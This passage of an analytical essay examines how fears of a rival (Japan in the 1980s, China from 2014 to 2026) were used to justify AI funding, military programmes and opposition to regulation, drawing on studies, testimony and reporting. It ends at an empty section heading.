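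The project ended in March 1993, a year later than planned. It cost 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and employed about 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). ICOT's researchers built workstations, parallel computers and an operating system, and tested them in areas such as chip design, genetic data and legal reasoning.

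The Fifth Generation researchers also had to design a new programming language. Prolog tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first fails, a process that researchers found hard to divide among many processors. Kazunori Ueda's language, GHC, let many parts of a program run at once. When several rules might apply, the computer chose one whose condition was met and permanently dropped the rest. GHC therefore suited parallel machines but lacked Prolog's automatic search for alternatives.

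The figures Kahaner reported imply that each processor made about 200,000 inferences a second. At that speed, 500 processors working together perfectly would reach the bottom of the project's target range. Furukawa forecast that a single large machine might reach the top of the range, 1 billion inferences a second, by about 2000.

In June 1992 ICOT asked ten foreign scientists to give short verdicts at a closed workshop in Tokyo. Fuchi chaired the workshop. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) described the guests as people who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), one of the guests, Wolfgang Bibel of the Technical University of Darmstadt, praised the use of logic as a single framework for designing both machines and software. Shapiro wrote that the event seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare"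 against the two MITI officials present, because one logic programmer after another praised the project and urged them to keep ICOT open.

Shapiro also wanted ICOT to continue, but was more critical of the project. He thought it had reached its technical goals and raised Japan's standing, but had not shown that logic programming was better than other methods. ICOT had developed its applications in an artificial setting instead of with people who needed them. Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less than the software in the long run, and some considered the large investment in hardware a mistake. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could use it.

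These evaluators had reason to be generous. Most worked on logic programming, and Shapiro had designed one of the languages that ICOT studied before it developed GHC. They judged the project partly by its effect on their field, much as Feigenbaum and McCarthy had judged it by its effect on theirs. Their admission that the project had not proved the method superior therefore carries more weight.

### Strategic Computing and the AI winter

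DARPA's programme also produced useful parts but not the intelligent machines it had promised. Its speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded the targets set in 1983. It helped make parallel computers practical, including the Connection Machine, built by the start-up Thinking Machines. But these computers were very hard to program for most purposes, and Thinking Machines later stopped making hardware.

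Expert systems and computer vision disappointed DARPA most. The agency wanted a general expert system it could adapt to any task, but researchers could not get the separate abilities to work together in one program. Vision programs could not reliably turn millions of points of light into a picture of a road and its obstacles, which ruled out the land vehicle DARPA had described. McCarthy had been right to object to an Apollo-style plan. Roland and Shiman similarly argued, 19 years after his objection, that planners can schedule the assembly of existing components but not the invention of new ones.

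Funding for AI began to shrink in the second half of the 1980s. A law to reduce the federal deficit led to budget cuts in 1986 and 1987. Reagan shielded the Strategic Defense Initiative, so programmes such as Strategic Computing lost more. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office late in 1987, saw little promise in expert systems and put more money into parallel computers. Private customers were losing interest too. Companies that sold computers built to run Lisp lost their market to cheaper general-purpose workstations, and Teknowledge and IntelliCorp turned to smaller niche markets. People in the field called this collapse an "AI winter", a term they had also used for the cuts of the 1970s.

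DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988. In the early 1990s it dropped machine intelligence as the programme's goal and moved towards high-performance computing, mainly for scientific calculation. Congress never received a formal account of what the programme had achieved, although DARPA's records show spending of slightly more than $1 billion.

By the end of the 1980s Japan seemed a greater threat to American interests than communism, as Roland and Shiman describe, but the fear had moved to other technologies and did not save AI's funding. DARPA and American chip makers jointly funded the Sematech consortium to compete with Japan in manufacturing. Several agencies had spent more on supercomputers, partly because they feared Japan's separate supercomputer project. Fear of a rival can help computing as a whole keep its funding even while one kind of computing falls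 out of favour.

### Did the mistaken fear pay for useful research?

One could defend the alarm about Japan on the grounds that it led the United States to fund useful research. Roland and Shiman judge that Strategic Computing probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme, and more effectively than most. They also report a claim that DART, a logistics program it produced, helped the United States enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI, but they give no calculation to support it.

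Some of the useful work did not depend on fear of Japan. MOSIS, a service that let university researchers design chips and have them made cheaply, was among Strategic Computing's clearest successes, but Kahn had started funding it before the programme existed. He had also raised his office's budget without a Japanese threat. The argument that the fear was useful is strongest for the extra money that Congress would have refused to an honest request, and nobody knows how much that was.

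The race with Japan may also have drawn attention away from better investments. Both countries built special machines for AI, which lost out to cheap general-purpose computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, served on the Defense Science Board's panel and recommended small, powerful microcomputers, which commercial demand was already improving. Kahn and his colleagues had largely ignored the personal computer, which the industry would eventually spend far more to develop than the $1 billion that DARPA spent. DARPA's head of network research kept networking out of Strategic Computing to avoid the program's politics and publicity, and the National Science Foundation took over the lead in supporting what became the internet.

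Almost any large research budget will produce something useful, so defending a false claim about a rival by pointing to the useful research it funded would excuse almost any such claim. This defence also ignores the harm of misleading Congress. Legislators who thought they were answering a Japanese threat could not properly weigh Kahn's actual argument, that American computer science had been short of money for years and was ready to use more.

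### Did Japan respond?

The claims about Japan were partly accurate. MITI was openly building parallel computers for AI, but the prediction that they would put Japan ahead of the United States was wrong. Roland and Shiman write that the American lead in AI and software grew during the decade. They credit many companies and programmes for this, and note that Japan had chosen the wrong path before the United States responded.

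Strategic Computing would probably have existed in some form without Japan. Kahn already wanted the money, Cooper wanted new ideas for DARPA, and Reagan was greatly increasing the defence budget. Japan's project helped win support for the programme and may have made it larger. MCC and Alvey depended more on the Japanese example, since the American military build-up doesn't explain them. There is little sign that Japan's project changed military doctrine. When DARPA added a battle management system for the army, it designed the system to serve a doctrine the army was already adopting.

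ICOT seems to have responded little to the American programme. The planners had set its objectives by the end of 1980, nearly three years before DARPA published its plan, and they kept to parallel inference until the end. ICOT did replace Prolog, but for a technical reason. Its average annual budget doubled from about 2.7 billion yen in the first stage to 5.5 billion in the second, as the project moved from basic research to building larger systems, which the original plan required. The increase could suggest a reaction only because the second stage began after Strategic Computing did. The project's extra year was for evaluating and improving the prototype. Kahaner mentions no change that ICOT made because of the Americans. Furukawa's account came from inside the project and was meant to explain its results, so MITI's private papers would be better evidence.

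The belief that Japan was about to overtake the United States was not self-fulfilling. Japan did not enlarge its aims to match DARPA's or start a military programme of its own. In the project's last year, MITI decided to give ICOT's software away, and then paid for two more years of work so that people in any country could run it on ordinary computers.

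## How the American and Chinese militaries read each other's AI plans, 2014–2021

In 2014 the Pentagon again put AI at the centre of a major plan, giving the growing strength of the Chinese and Russian armed forces as its reason. Over the next seven years, American and Chinese officials and officers repeatedly cited each other's plans to justify their own. They did much of this in public speeches, strategies and journal articles, so the order of events is fairly clear, although both governments keep their internal assessments secret.

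### The Third Offset Strategy

In November 2014, US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced the plan that became known as the Third Offset Strategy. The name referred to two earlier US efforts to offset an opponent's strengths with technology, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth aircraft, precision weapons and battle networks. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, explains in an essay for the Hoover Institution that China and Russia had improved their networks of sensors and command systems, and had weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. Pentagon leaders hoped to regain the advantage with learning systems, teams of humans and machines, and autonomous weapons.

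In a January 2015 speech quoted in *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (Bächle and Bareis, 2022), Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, who led the effort, warned that doubts about American military superiority would weaken "our ability to deter potential adversaries". His claim about rivals was broadly accurate, but it mainly concerned missiles and networks that China already had, and the Pentagon chose AI as its response to them.

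*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* finds that many Chinese analysts thought the United States wanted to use AI to preserve its military lead over China and Russia. The paper examines 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers worked at military institutes, universities and companies. The first article, in 1988, cited American progress on computer systems for supporting decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency". Hardly anyone else wrote about the subject until 2015, when interest began to grow quickly. In 2017, Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up".

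Wang correctly understood that the American plan was meant to preserve a lead. But Wang's employer, CETC, also stood to gain from the advice, because it made military electronics and was testing swarms of up to 200 drones. The sample probably exaggerates Chinese enthusiasm as well, since people who doubt that AI matters in war seldom write articles about it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo were exceptions, warning in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

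This first exchange was a security dilemma. American officials thought they were restoring their ability to deter an attack, while Chinese analysts thought the Americans were extending a lead they already had.

### AlphaGo and the White House reports

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. About 280 million people in China watched live. DeepMind refused to work with armed forces (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*), but Chinese officers drew a military lesson from the match. The most cited of the 140 articles explained how AlphaGo worked and how similar programs might help commanders. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never recover,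 "because war may not give you time to catch up".

Senior officers agreed. According to Kania, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, wrote that AlphaGo had demonstrated AI's great potential in command, war games and decision-making. This is better evidence of military thinking than the academic articles, because the department helps run the armed forces. But AlphaGo's success was weak evidence for the department's conclusion, because both Go players can see the whole board and neither can change the rules, whereas commanders in a war have to act on partial and often false information.

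That October, the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for government AI research. Many Chinese strategists concluded that the United States was about to make AI a national strategy. Horowitz describes the American policy as mostly concerned with regulation, and writes that work on it paused after Donald Trump became president in January 2017. These strategists had therefore overestimated the American government's commitment to AI. They may have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that the American government works like their own. A plan from China's central government carries far more weight with officials than a White House report does after a change of president.

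### Project Maven and China's national plan

In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven to develop software for analysing drone video. He wrote in the founding memorandum that the Pentagon needed AI to keep its advantage over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors. Yet the first users were to be analysts in the campaign against Islamic State, who had more drone video than they could watch. The Pentagon would probably have wanted such software even if China had had no AI programme.

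Three months later China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) quotes the plan's description of AI as "a new focus of international competition". The State Council also said that the leading developed countries were making AI a major strategy to protect their security and competitiveness. It wanted AI to support military command, war games and equipment, and made cooperation between civilian and military researchers one of the plan's six main tasks.

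The claim about other countries was exaggerated. The United States had a research plan, but its new government was paying little attention to it, and France and Germany did not publish their AI strategies until 2018. China's plan then helped make the claim true. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for an American national strategy later in 2017, and Trump launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019. Kania writes that concern about China influenced the calls for a national strategy.

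This comes closer to a self-fulfilling prophecy than most of the earlier cases, but it does not fully meet Merton's definition. The Chinese claim was exaggerated but partly true, and the United States had its own reasons to support a technology in which its companies led the world. Fear of America also did not create Chinese AI research, which the government had funded since the late 1980s. Kania judges that concern about Western superiority in AI "catalyzed to some extent" China's decision to give AI strong state support.

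The text of China's plan is better evidence of American influence. Analysts have found considerable similarities between it and the 2016 American documents, from broad objectives to particular recommendations. China might well have written a national AI plan without the American documents, but the plan would probably have been different.

### Putin's remark

On 1 September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that AI offered enormous opportunities and unpredictable threats, and that the country that led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added, in a part that people rarely quote, that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead.

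Putin's remark was about the size of the prize, not about what any country was building. In the models described earlier, a larger prize can make racing attractive even to a state that trusts its rival. Horowitz opened his article with the remark, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, mentioned it immediately after China's plan when introducing a report on Chinese military AI by Kania (2017). Neither was wrong to quote Putin, but a leader's speculation in front of students is poor evidence about Russian weapons and no evidence about Chinese ones.

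### "Intelligentized" warfare

That October the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, told the Communist Party's congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization". The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, describes its modernization in stages, starting with mechanization and then "informatization", which meant connecting forces through sensors and networks. "Intelligentization" means using AI throughout the armed forces, in command, logistics and training as well as in weapons. In July 2019 the government wrote in a defence white paper that intelligent warfare was approaching, and accused the United States of undermining "global strategic stability". By then, during its exchange with the United States, China had made AI part of its official account of how wars would be fought.

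Kania found that the PLA studies American methods closely to make up for having little recent combat experience. China's policy of getting companies and universities to work on military technology drew partly on American examples. Its interest in radio jamming that adapts to an opponent came partly from concern about similar American work.

But Chinese planners also looked for ways to avoid matching the United States weapon for weapon. They have long favoured "trump card" weapons aimed at an enemy's weak points, and saw swarms of cheap drones as a way to overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. China's Military Museum displays a picture of such an attack. Kania cautioned that most of these systems were still in research or testing, and that watching a swarm fly does not reveal how autonomous it is. She also suspected that China had deliberately let English-language media report a classified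 programme to put AI on submarines. A country may publicise its weapons to frighten rivals, as Khrushchev did with his boasts about missiles.

Writers in both countries imagined similar futures. In 2016 an instructor at a Chinese army college wrote of a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions. In 2017 two American authors called much the same idea "hyperwar". Work asked in 2016 how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Scharre (2021), who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, quotes the question in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. Work had no report of such weapons, and his question depended only on the possibility that a rival might build them.

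In a June 2019 CNAS paper, Work and a co-author argued that China might be close to defeating the American armed forces with an offset strategy of its own. They conceded that Chinese strategists "do not explicitly describe their aims in this manner". Work, who had been the Pentagon's chief advocate of an offset strategy, was now using the same idea to explain China's behaviour. This looks like mirror-imaging, but the argument might still be correct, because Chinese officers had been reading Work's speeches.

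### The National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to recommend what the government should do about AI. Schmidt chaired it and Work was vice-chair. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade. They recommended much more public spending on research, faster military adoption of AI, and tighter export controls on the machines that make advanced chips.

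The Chinese authors, by contrast, admired American AI and wrote mostly about catching up, and several complained that China was slow to put AI to military use. In Washington, some former officials and commentators were saying that China had already won. The commission's forecast was more careful, and Chinese analysts could have been right that China was behind in 2021 even if it was going to lead by 2031. But in each country, people who wanted more money for military AI tended to describe their own side as the one in danger. The American commission had the same weakness as Wang Li's article, because Work had started the programmes the commission wanted to expand.

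The commissioners also predicted that Russia and China would probably test their military AI less thoroughly than the United States, and might therefore use unsafe systems. They argued that the United States should respond by testing its own systems more carefully and developing common standards with its allies. Others could use the same prediction to argue that careful testing would put the United States at a disadvantage. At least some Chinese writers, including Li and Du, also worried about adopting AI too quickly, but this was a minority view in the 140 articles.

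### Two studies of official documents

Bareis and Katzenbach closely read 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany to study how governments justified their AI plans. They grouped recurring themes and worked out how these combined into an argument. All four governments presented AI as an unstoppable revolution and international competition as a reason to join it, then called for national leadership to steer it. Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this is inconsistent, because leaders who describe a technology as unstoppable leave themselves little to decide.

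The governments differed much more over what AI was for, as the table shows.

| Country | How it described the competition | What it wanted from AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | A new focus of rivalry between countries | Social order, public safety and better living standards |
| United States | A lead that America must keep | Growth in industry and opportunities for workers, with little regulation |
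| France | A market in which to use French and European strengths | Progress in medicine and transport, guided by humanist values |
| Germany | A contest in which "the fast beat the slow" | Stronger manufacturing and more self-determination for citizens |

Bareis and Katzenbach use van Lente's work to argue that these promises could become requirements, because a government that announces a grand plan comes under pressure to deliver it. They did not trace budgets, so their study cannot show how much funding resulted from the talk of competition. They also left out the two White House reports of 2016, which had made a strong impression in China. Still, Germany and France used the language of a race although they had little prospect of leading it, so a government can evidently find such language useful without having a military rival.

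In the second study, Bächle and Bareis interpret 38 American and Chinese documents, including statements to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, as messages from each country to the other. In their account, American officials presented the United States as a rightful leader under threat, while China first spoke as an underdog and later as a confident great power.

Bächle and Bareis's best evidence is how the two governments defined an autonomous weapon, since both definitions left each country free to build what it liked. The Pentagon's definition covers any weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Bächle and Bareis argue that this includes the Phalanx gun, which has defended American warships since the 1980s, so new weapons can seem like a continuation of old ones. In 2018 China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that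 nobody could stop, that killed regardless of the target, and that learned in ways exceeding human expectations. No army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would have prohibited almost nothing.

Some of Bächle and Bareis's other evidence is weaker. In December 2020, a briefing paper for Congress noted that the United States might have to develop autonomous weapons if "potential U.S. adversaries" did so. A year later, the wording had changed to "U.S. competitors". They call this a carefully orchestrated tightening of rhetoric, but "competitors" is arguably the milder word. The paper also came from Congress's research service, which does not speak for the Pentagon.

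Bächle and Bareis acknowledge that they do not speak Chinese and relied on official translations. Those translations suit a study of what China wanted foreigners to hear, but they show little about what Chinese officers believed. The 140 articles are better evidence of those beliefs because they were written for Chinese readers. They contain much more anxiety about American progress than China's official statements do, and an American analyst who read only the translations would have missed it.

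*National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (Bareis, 2025) describes policymakers as "victims and perpetrators" of exaggeration about AI. This description fits the exchange from 2014 to 2019, when officials in each country took the other's publicity seriously and then added to it.

### Was it an arms race?

Scharre thought "arms race" was the wrong term. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase their military spending abnormally fast, at the same time and because of each other. Military budgets had historically grown by 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%.

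Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, but found that military spending on AI was far too small. The research firm Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion. Companies spent far more on AI, but mostly on products other than weapons.

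This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns how fast spending grows, while 0.7% is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its whole budget would have grown by only about 0.7%, so the test could miss an intense contest over a technology that still takes up little of the budget. Scharre also gave no figure for China, and a race needs at least two participants. His figures show that AI was not driving a general arms race in 2020, but not whether rivalry was making AI spending grow unusually fast.

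Spending figures are more useful as a test of whether officials meant what they said. Horowitz had already noticed a gap between the Pentagon's enthusiasm for AI and its budget. For example, the navy had chosen to buy a drone that refuels other aircraft instead of an advanced armed one. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that Bloomberg had put AI at about 1% of the defence budget. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority," he said, adding that the F-35 fighter was the real priority. He dated the estimate to "a couple years ago". It may be the earlier figure rounded up, so it does not prove that the share had grown.

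### What spending misses

The strongest objection to Scharre's test is that money is a poor measure of military AI. Nobody can count algorithms as they count ships, and even the Pentagon does not know exactly how much it spends on AI. Companies pay for most of the research, and an armed force can adopt the results for much less than they cost to develop. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists other possible measures, such as military systems in use, manufacturing capacity and adoption by businesses, but warns that carefully selected statistics can support any story.

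How armed forces use a technology may also matter more than what they spend on it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields and changed naval warfare. Scharre now describes the contest over AI as an "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that a six-to-twelve-month lead for American AI companies means nothing if the American armed forces are five or ten years behind those companies.

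Horowitz expected that countries unable to observe each other's progress in AI would assume the worst. The United States learned from satellite photographs of missile sites that the missile gap was false, but such photographs cannot show how good a targeting program is. Small budgets would not reassure a rival who believed that the important work was hidden in software or paid for by companies.

Scharre called the competition a security dilemma and worried most about speed. If one side uses machines to make decisions faster, the other may feel forced to do the same, until neither has much control over how a war escalates or ends. He compared this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. War has no equivalent of the regulators who can halt trading during a crash.

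Scharre's other concern was that armed forces that believed they were in a race would cut corners on testing. CNAS (2019), summarizing an earlier article of his, described the perception of a race as a greater danger than falling behind. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, and no rival was building a similar aircraft, so the example shows that hurry can kill people but not that fear of a rival causes the hurry. Scharre's history of poison gas is more relevant to that second claim. Germany developed gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on it, and both sides' soldiers then suffered without either side gaining much.

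### What has changed since

In 2021 Scharre advised governments to stop talking about an AI arms race, because such talk might encourage others to take shortcuts, but the Pentagon has since done the opposite. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, who became defence secretary in 2025, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", or AI that does not do quite what people intend. This is a clear case of a senior official using a race to justify accepting more risk, though it doesn't prove that the Pentagon has fielded unsafe systems.

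Spending has become a weaker argument against the term too. Chatham House (April 2026) found that investment in AI with both military and civilian uses was accelerating around the world, and that AI companies were increasingly involved in defence. Smaller countries were also investing, partly because they feared depending on others for technology. The competition is therefore broader than a contest between two rivals, which makes it harder to attribute any one country's spending to fear of another.

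China has been preparing to defeat American AI as well as to match it. Defense One (2025) describes a Chinese exercise in which one side used AI to help find and destroy the other's artillery. Many of the targets it fired at were decoys, and firing revealed where its own guns were. It had lost more than half of its firing units by the time the exercise stopped. The PLA calls such tactics "counter-AI warfare", and they resemble the cheap countermeasures that the Soviet Union planned against Star Wars. They may work less well in a real war, since decoys that fool a Chinese targeting system might not fool an American one.

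## The claim that China is racing to build AGI, 2017–2026

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, began warning American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?* (New Yorker, April 2026). He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When the officials asked for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*. American intelligence agencies found no evidence of the Chinese programme, Kanchwala reported in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026).

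The official's verdict on how Altman used the claim does not prove that Altman invented it. The national AI plan that China published in July 2017 was not a crash programme for AGI, though rumour could have exaggerated it. No Chinese project like the one Altman described has come to light since. OpenAI eventually got its billions from Microsoft and other investors, not from the US government.

Altman had wanted such a project before he cited China. In May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI, Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Marantz added that the enemy in such comparisons was China in discussions of national security and Google in discussions of business. At DARPA in 1983, Robert Kahn similarly changed the threat he cited from Japan to the Soviet Union while keeping the same technical plan.

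In 2017 Greg Brockman, another co-founder, considered a "countries plan". As Landymore describes it, OpenAI would have played powers such as China and Russia against each other, perhaps by starting a bidding war for its technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, called this a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In the earlier models, Altman's claim would have raised p, the government's estimate of the probability that its rival was racing, while Brockman's plan would have changed the payoffs by making restraint more dangerous for any country that refused to pay. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

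### From an essay to a Manhattan Project proposal

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought AI might soon improve itself so quickly that whoever led then would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected China's leaders to realize how much AGI mattered, and thought the survival of the free world depended on the outcome of the race. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to stay ahead.

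Unlike Altman, who had described a programme that supposedly existed, Aschenbrenner predicted a future one, so China's activities in 2024 could not refute him. His prediction also assumed that Chinese leaders would come to see AGI as he did. This may be mirror-imaging, although reading his essay could also help persuade them.

Aschenbrenner soon started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. It manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He profits if governments and companies follow his advice, but someone who sincerely believed the essay would make the same investments. The fund is therefore a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

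People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set one up and protect it from spies, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea into the mainstream. Five months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a government programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted that China would wake up to AGI, but Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, now told Reuters that China was already racing. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces.

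Senior officials in the Biden administration seem to have believed something similar. Shortly before these officials left office in January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with them had returned to the subject of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage in which the reporters recalled officials saying that they calculated every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". Background conversations are better evidence of belief than speeches, but officials still expect reporters to publish their views. Internal memos would be better evidence, but they remain secret.

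### A race with a different finish line

President Trump kept the language of a race but changed what winning meant. In July 2025 his government published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". Officials promised to remove regulations, speed up the building of data centres, discourage states from regulating AI and get the Pentagon to buy more AI. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Sriram Krishnan, another adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

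Biden's officials restricted sales of advanced chips to China to stop it from building AGI first. The main reason for stopping China disappears if AGI is not close, and Trump's government later allowed some of those sales. Both governments cited a race with China, but for nearly opposite policies. Each may have been sincere, since different people held office and disagreed about AGI. But if officials can keep citing a race while changing what it is for, the race alone explains little about which policy they choose.

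The order of events also weakens the common explanation that Trump deregulated AI in response to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that rescinding Biden's safety reporting rules was one of Trump's first acts in office, and that an order to change other policies that might hold AI back followed within days. DeepSeek released R1 on the day he rescinded the rules, too late for it to have been the reason, though David Sacks then said that it proved Trump right.

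### China as an argument against regulation

Companies had cited competition with China to argue against regulation long before the Action Plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules.

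*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found that industry witnesses at Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 often made the same case, that American rules would give China a lead. One speaker at those hearings cautioned senators against copying China's AI regulations. These arguments are hard to combine, because if China regulates AI heavily, American rules will not necessarily give it a lead.

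In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said he objected because it regulated models by their size, whether or not anyone used them for something risky. The warning about China may have influenced him, but he did not give it as a reason publicly.

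By 2025 the argument was popular with both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes two senators, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, who both said at a hearing in May 2025 that America should beat China. Altman testified at the same hearing and asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to China, including one for looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

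The fullest account of this lobbying is *When the chips are down* (2026), a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It traces how technology companies used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, tighter export controls. For example, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The dates suggest such warnings may have helped, but AI was also improving rapidly, and the armed forces might have asked for more money anyway.

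Companies that agree the US is racing China often want opposite policies. The AI developer Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology widely. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Yi-Ling Liu wrote the Transformer article, which presents much of the study to general readers, and her co-author Hashim edits Transformer. Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the journalism centre where Liu works. The foundation was involved in the events the article covers, since it gave OpenAI $30 million and funded CSET and RAND, two research organizations that Liu thinks shaped the Biden government's views. Liu discloses these ties and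 criticizes organizations the foundation has supported, so the article does not read as a defence of its funder. Most of the evidence about lobbying is public, so readers can check the advertisements and testimony, but Liu's judgements about who influenced whom are harder to check.

### What China is trying to build

American speakers often conflate three claims: that Chinese AI is nearly as good as American AI, that Chinese companies want to build AGI, and that China's government is racing to build AGI first to dominate the world. There is good evidence that Chinese AI is close behind and that several companies want AGI, but much weaker evidence that the government is racing to build it.

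The AI+ Initiative, which sets out the Chinese government's main plans for using AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Officials want to spread AI through industry, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, the government said it would "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu considers this wording cautious because it does not commit the country to any particular approach. The Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so it may suggest a widely useful tool rather than a machine that outperforms people.

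Liu also points out that the government has not brought the country's computing power under central control, which she thinks a large state programme for AGI would require. This is fair evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it does not rule out a race. The American government hasn't centralized computing power either, yet American companies are competing to build AGI.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American funding, because Zhipu is a young company and Alibaba can pay for research out of a much larger business. Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that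 larger language models will achieve it and thinks AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

Some of this apparent restraint may come from scarcity. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. Those laboratories may start racing if they get more of both. People who fear China can therefore accept most of Liu's evidence and still conclude that the chip restrictions should stay.

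Chinese models have meanwhile come close to American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two or three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. The difference hardly matters for drafting text or routine programming, according to Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026). But American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese companies control about 10%. Comparisons of public models may also understate the gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger unreleased models.

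### The case for racing anyway

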